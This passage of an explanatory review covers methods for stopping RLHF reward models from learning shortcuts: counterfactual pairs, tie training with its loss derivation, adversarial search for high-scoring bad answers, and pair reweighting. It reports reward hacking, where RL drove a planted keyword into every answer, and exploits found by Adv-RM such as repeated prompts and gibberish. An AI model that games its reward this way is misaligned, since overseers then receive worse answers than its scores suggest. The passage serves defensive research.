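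With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with Liu and colleagues' method, and 87.8% with Crome. Most of Crome's gain came from safety and reasoning questions. Crome also did better on 21 of reWordBench's 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy there was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and the older method's was 21.5% lower, so Crome's advantage on altered pairs comes mostly from being more accurate in general.

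When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45% of cases and the older method's better in 22%. This test measures how well Crome selects answers, but reinforcement learning could still expose weaknesses in it.

Crome doesn't require a list of the shortcuts, but it does require a language model that can identify the real qualities and edit them separately. Its pairs therefore take more compute to produce than reshuffled ones. A proof that the method recovers the real qualities assumes ideal edits that don't affect style, an assumption Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

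### Traces of the model that writes the answers

A language model that edits answers may introduce shortcuts of its own, as GPT-4 did when it wrote NLI pairs. A model asked to improve answers might always add an example, and a reward model could then learn to give higher scores to answers that contain examples.

Crome has some protection against this. The rewritten answer wins when the edit improves it and loses when the edit makes it worse, so signs of rewriting alone don't consistently predict the winner. The ties also make the reward model less likely to favour traces of the edits, although it could still use them when an answer fits the question. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the editing model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the weaker Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on RewardBench was 85.2%, above the older method's 82.5%. Both editors come from Google and may leave similar traces, but neither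 wrote RewardBench's pairs, so recognising those traces is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The problem is harder when the policy writes the answers that the judge compares. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. They had GPT-4.1 rank the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the pairs only the winner mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the loser did. The data therefore contained almost no conflict cases for the rule "prefer the answer that mentions AI".

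When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the keyword "AI" higher 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%. Existing methods for making RLHF more robust didn't fix this without making the answers worse.

Correcting the reward model may not be enough in such a case. Even reward models without the bias selected more answers that mentioned "AI" as the number of candidates grew, because this policy's answers really were better when they did. The experiment doesn't show how often such a link between keyword and quality arises naturally.

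### Ties with random winners

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed why ties weaken a shortcut. In their main example, a language model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determine which is better, while features such as lobby size are irrelevant but usually accompany quality in the training data. A tied pair might contain two hotels that match in price, distance and rating but have lobbies of different sizes. One of the two is then labelled the winner at random.

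Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and w is the weight on lobby size. Let s be the winner's lobby size minus the loser's, and let β be a constant that scales the scores. If lobby size is unrelated to the other features, it can be treated separately, and for small score differences its loss on a pair is

log(1 + e^(−βws)) ≈ log 2 − βws/2 + β²w²s²/8

Let μ be the average of s over the ordinary pairs and λ the average of s². The average loss is lowest when

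w = 2μ / (βλ)

The model therefore gives lobby size a positive weight whenever winners have larger lobbies on average. Collecting more pairs from the same source wouldn't change this.

In a tie, s is positive as often as it is negative, so the middle term of the loss averages to zero. The last term remains, and it penalises any weight on lobby size, positive or negative. If ordinary pairs make up a share α of the data, and the average of s² over the ties is σ², then

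new weight / old weight = αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

With 25% ties, the weight falls by 25% if σ² equals λ and by 62.5% if σ² is five times λ. The ties don't penalise the weights on price or rating, because the two hotels don't differ in those features.

If lobby size is correlated with quality, the original weight is proportional to μ − bν, where ν is the winner's average advantage in quality and b is the slope that best predicts differences in lobby size from differences in quality. Moya and colleagues prove that either a difference in averages or a correlation with quality "generically" gives an irrelevant feature some weight. But the two effects cancel if winners have larger lobbies only because better hotels tend to have larger lobbies. The model learns the shortcut only if the feature predicts winning in some way beyond its correlation with quality, for example because it sways the judges.

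The derivation assumes that training only reweights fixed features, that score differences stay small, and that irrelevant features don't affect the judge's true preference. The formula matched the measured weights in linear models, which is evidence about mechanism for those models only. The evidence for language models is behavioural. Moya and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO and tested how often it chose the better hotel.

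| Training data | Usual correlations | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two sets with ties were the same size, so the ten-point difference in the last column can't come from extra data.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) studied which ties help most. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so they selected the ties whose answers the model scored most differently. A model trained with 500 selected ties got 92.1% of a reversed hotel test right, compared with 74.6% for one trained with 500 random ties. Some ties increased the model's reliance on irrelevant features, possibly because equalizing one pair's scores can increase the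 weight on another feature.

Developers need answers of equal quality but don't have to name the shortcut. *Tie Training Can Make DPO RLHF Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a post about the first of these studies, suggests using comparisons that judges marked as equal, which some companies apparently discard. Developers could also have a language model change an answer in many ways and have people check that its quality stayed the same. A reader objected that a judge can only tell whether two answers look equally good. The researchers agreed that training on ties can't take a model beyond the judge's most careful assessment, but said it still reduces the model's reliance on cues that would fool a hasty judge. They haven't yet tested the method on real preference data or on problems such as sycophancy.

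If the developer can name the shortcut, conflict cases have a stronger effect per example than ties. But too many of them can make the model penalize the feature, whereas ties stop having an effect once the feature's weight reaches zero. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in style, always labels the answer in the usually losing style as the winner, and weights these pairs just enough to cancel the average bias. This depends on estimating the bias correctly, and it doesn't remove the part of the bias that comes from a correlation between style and facts.

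### Searching for bad answers that score well

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to find a reward model's mistakes. The method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model for comparison. It rewards the policy for answers with a high value of

(target model's score) − λ × (second model's score)

provided the target model scores the answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. With λ set to around 10, the policy looks for answers that the second model strongly dislikes. A filter then keeps only those on which the disagreement is unusually large.

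The flaws it found were often crude. One leading reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. People checked a sample of these attacks on each model and agreed in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively, that the high-scoring answer was worse.

To correct such a flaw, Bukharin and colleagues pair the bad answer with an ordinary one that scored above average, and label the ordinary one better. For example, a normal recipe would be labeled better than an answer that repeats the egg question. They add about 1,000 such pairs, train a new reward model from scratch, and search again. After two rounds, they no longer found successful attacks. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, probably because the pairs were too similar. Questions that people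 wrote to fool BERT were also too similar to each other.

The main benefit appeared during policy training, where policies improved for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model before their answers got worse. In a simulated setting where the true score was known, the best policy was only slightly better, so the method mostly made training more stable. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed most of the benefit. These results don't show what changed inside the reward model.

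No one has to identify the shortcut in advance, but the second reward model must not share it. In the simulated setting, the two reward models were trained on the same pairs in different orders, so they could easily have shared a preference for length. Even so, the resulting policies showed little of the usual growth in answer length. The process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

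### Reweighting the existing pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) extended Wang and Murfet's earlier approach from bracket checkers to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They kept a public set of 74,508 preference pairs but changed how much each pair counted in training.

The researchers used RM-Bench to measure the bias toward length and formatting. The benchmark has short, detailed and formatted versions of right and wrong answers. In its Easy pairs, the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. Hard pairs reverse this, so a model that favours length or formatting does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

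The method samples many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model that still fit the training data well. For each training pair, it checks whether copies with a lower loss on that pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard pairs. If they do, giving the pair more weight should improve performance on Hard pairs. The researchers then calculate weights intended to lower the loss on Hard pairs and raise it on Easy ones, and retrain the model. About 5% of the training pairs got negative weights. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in these pairs, so the model trained on the opposite of the judge's choice.

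A training pair in which a full answer to a harmless question beats a short refusal teaches the model not to refuse unnecessarily, but it also rewards length. The new weights tended to be lower for pairs in which the longer answer won. Accuracy on one group of Easy pairs, about safe requests that a model should answer, fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of this drop to training pairs in which a short refusal lost, and confirmed this by experiment. They then set a second target that treated each subject area separately.

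| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| First target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Second target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With the first target, the gap between the Easy and Hard scores shrank from 45 percentage points to 17, but the two scores still added up to 130%. The model had become less biased but no better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the second target, the sum rose to about 135%, but the RewardBench 2 score fell more than it had with the first.

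The method can work on a bias that nobody can describe, as long as a benchmark measures it. It needs no new training pairs, but it does require sampling altered models, trying different targets and retraining. The Hard scores are a generous test because the researchers used the same benchmark to calculate the weights and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets.

Wang and colleagues argue that the altered copies reflect the model's internal structure, but they measured only loss on training and benchmark pairs, so their results are evidence about scores rather than mechanism. The weights seem to capture something about the data, since those calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in Llama 3.1 8B.
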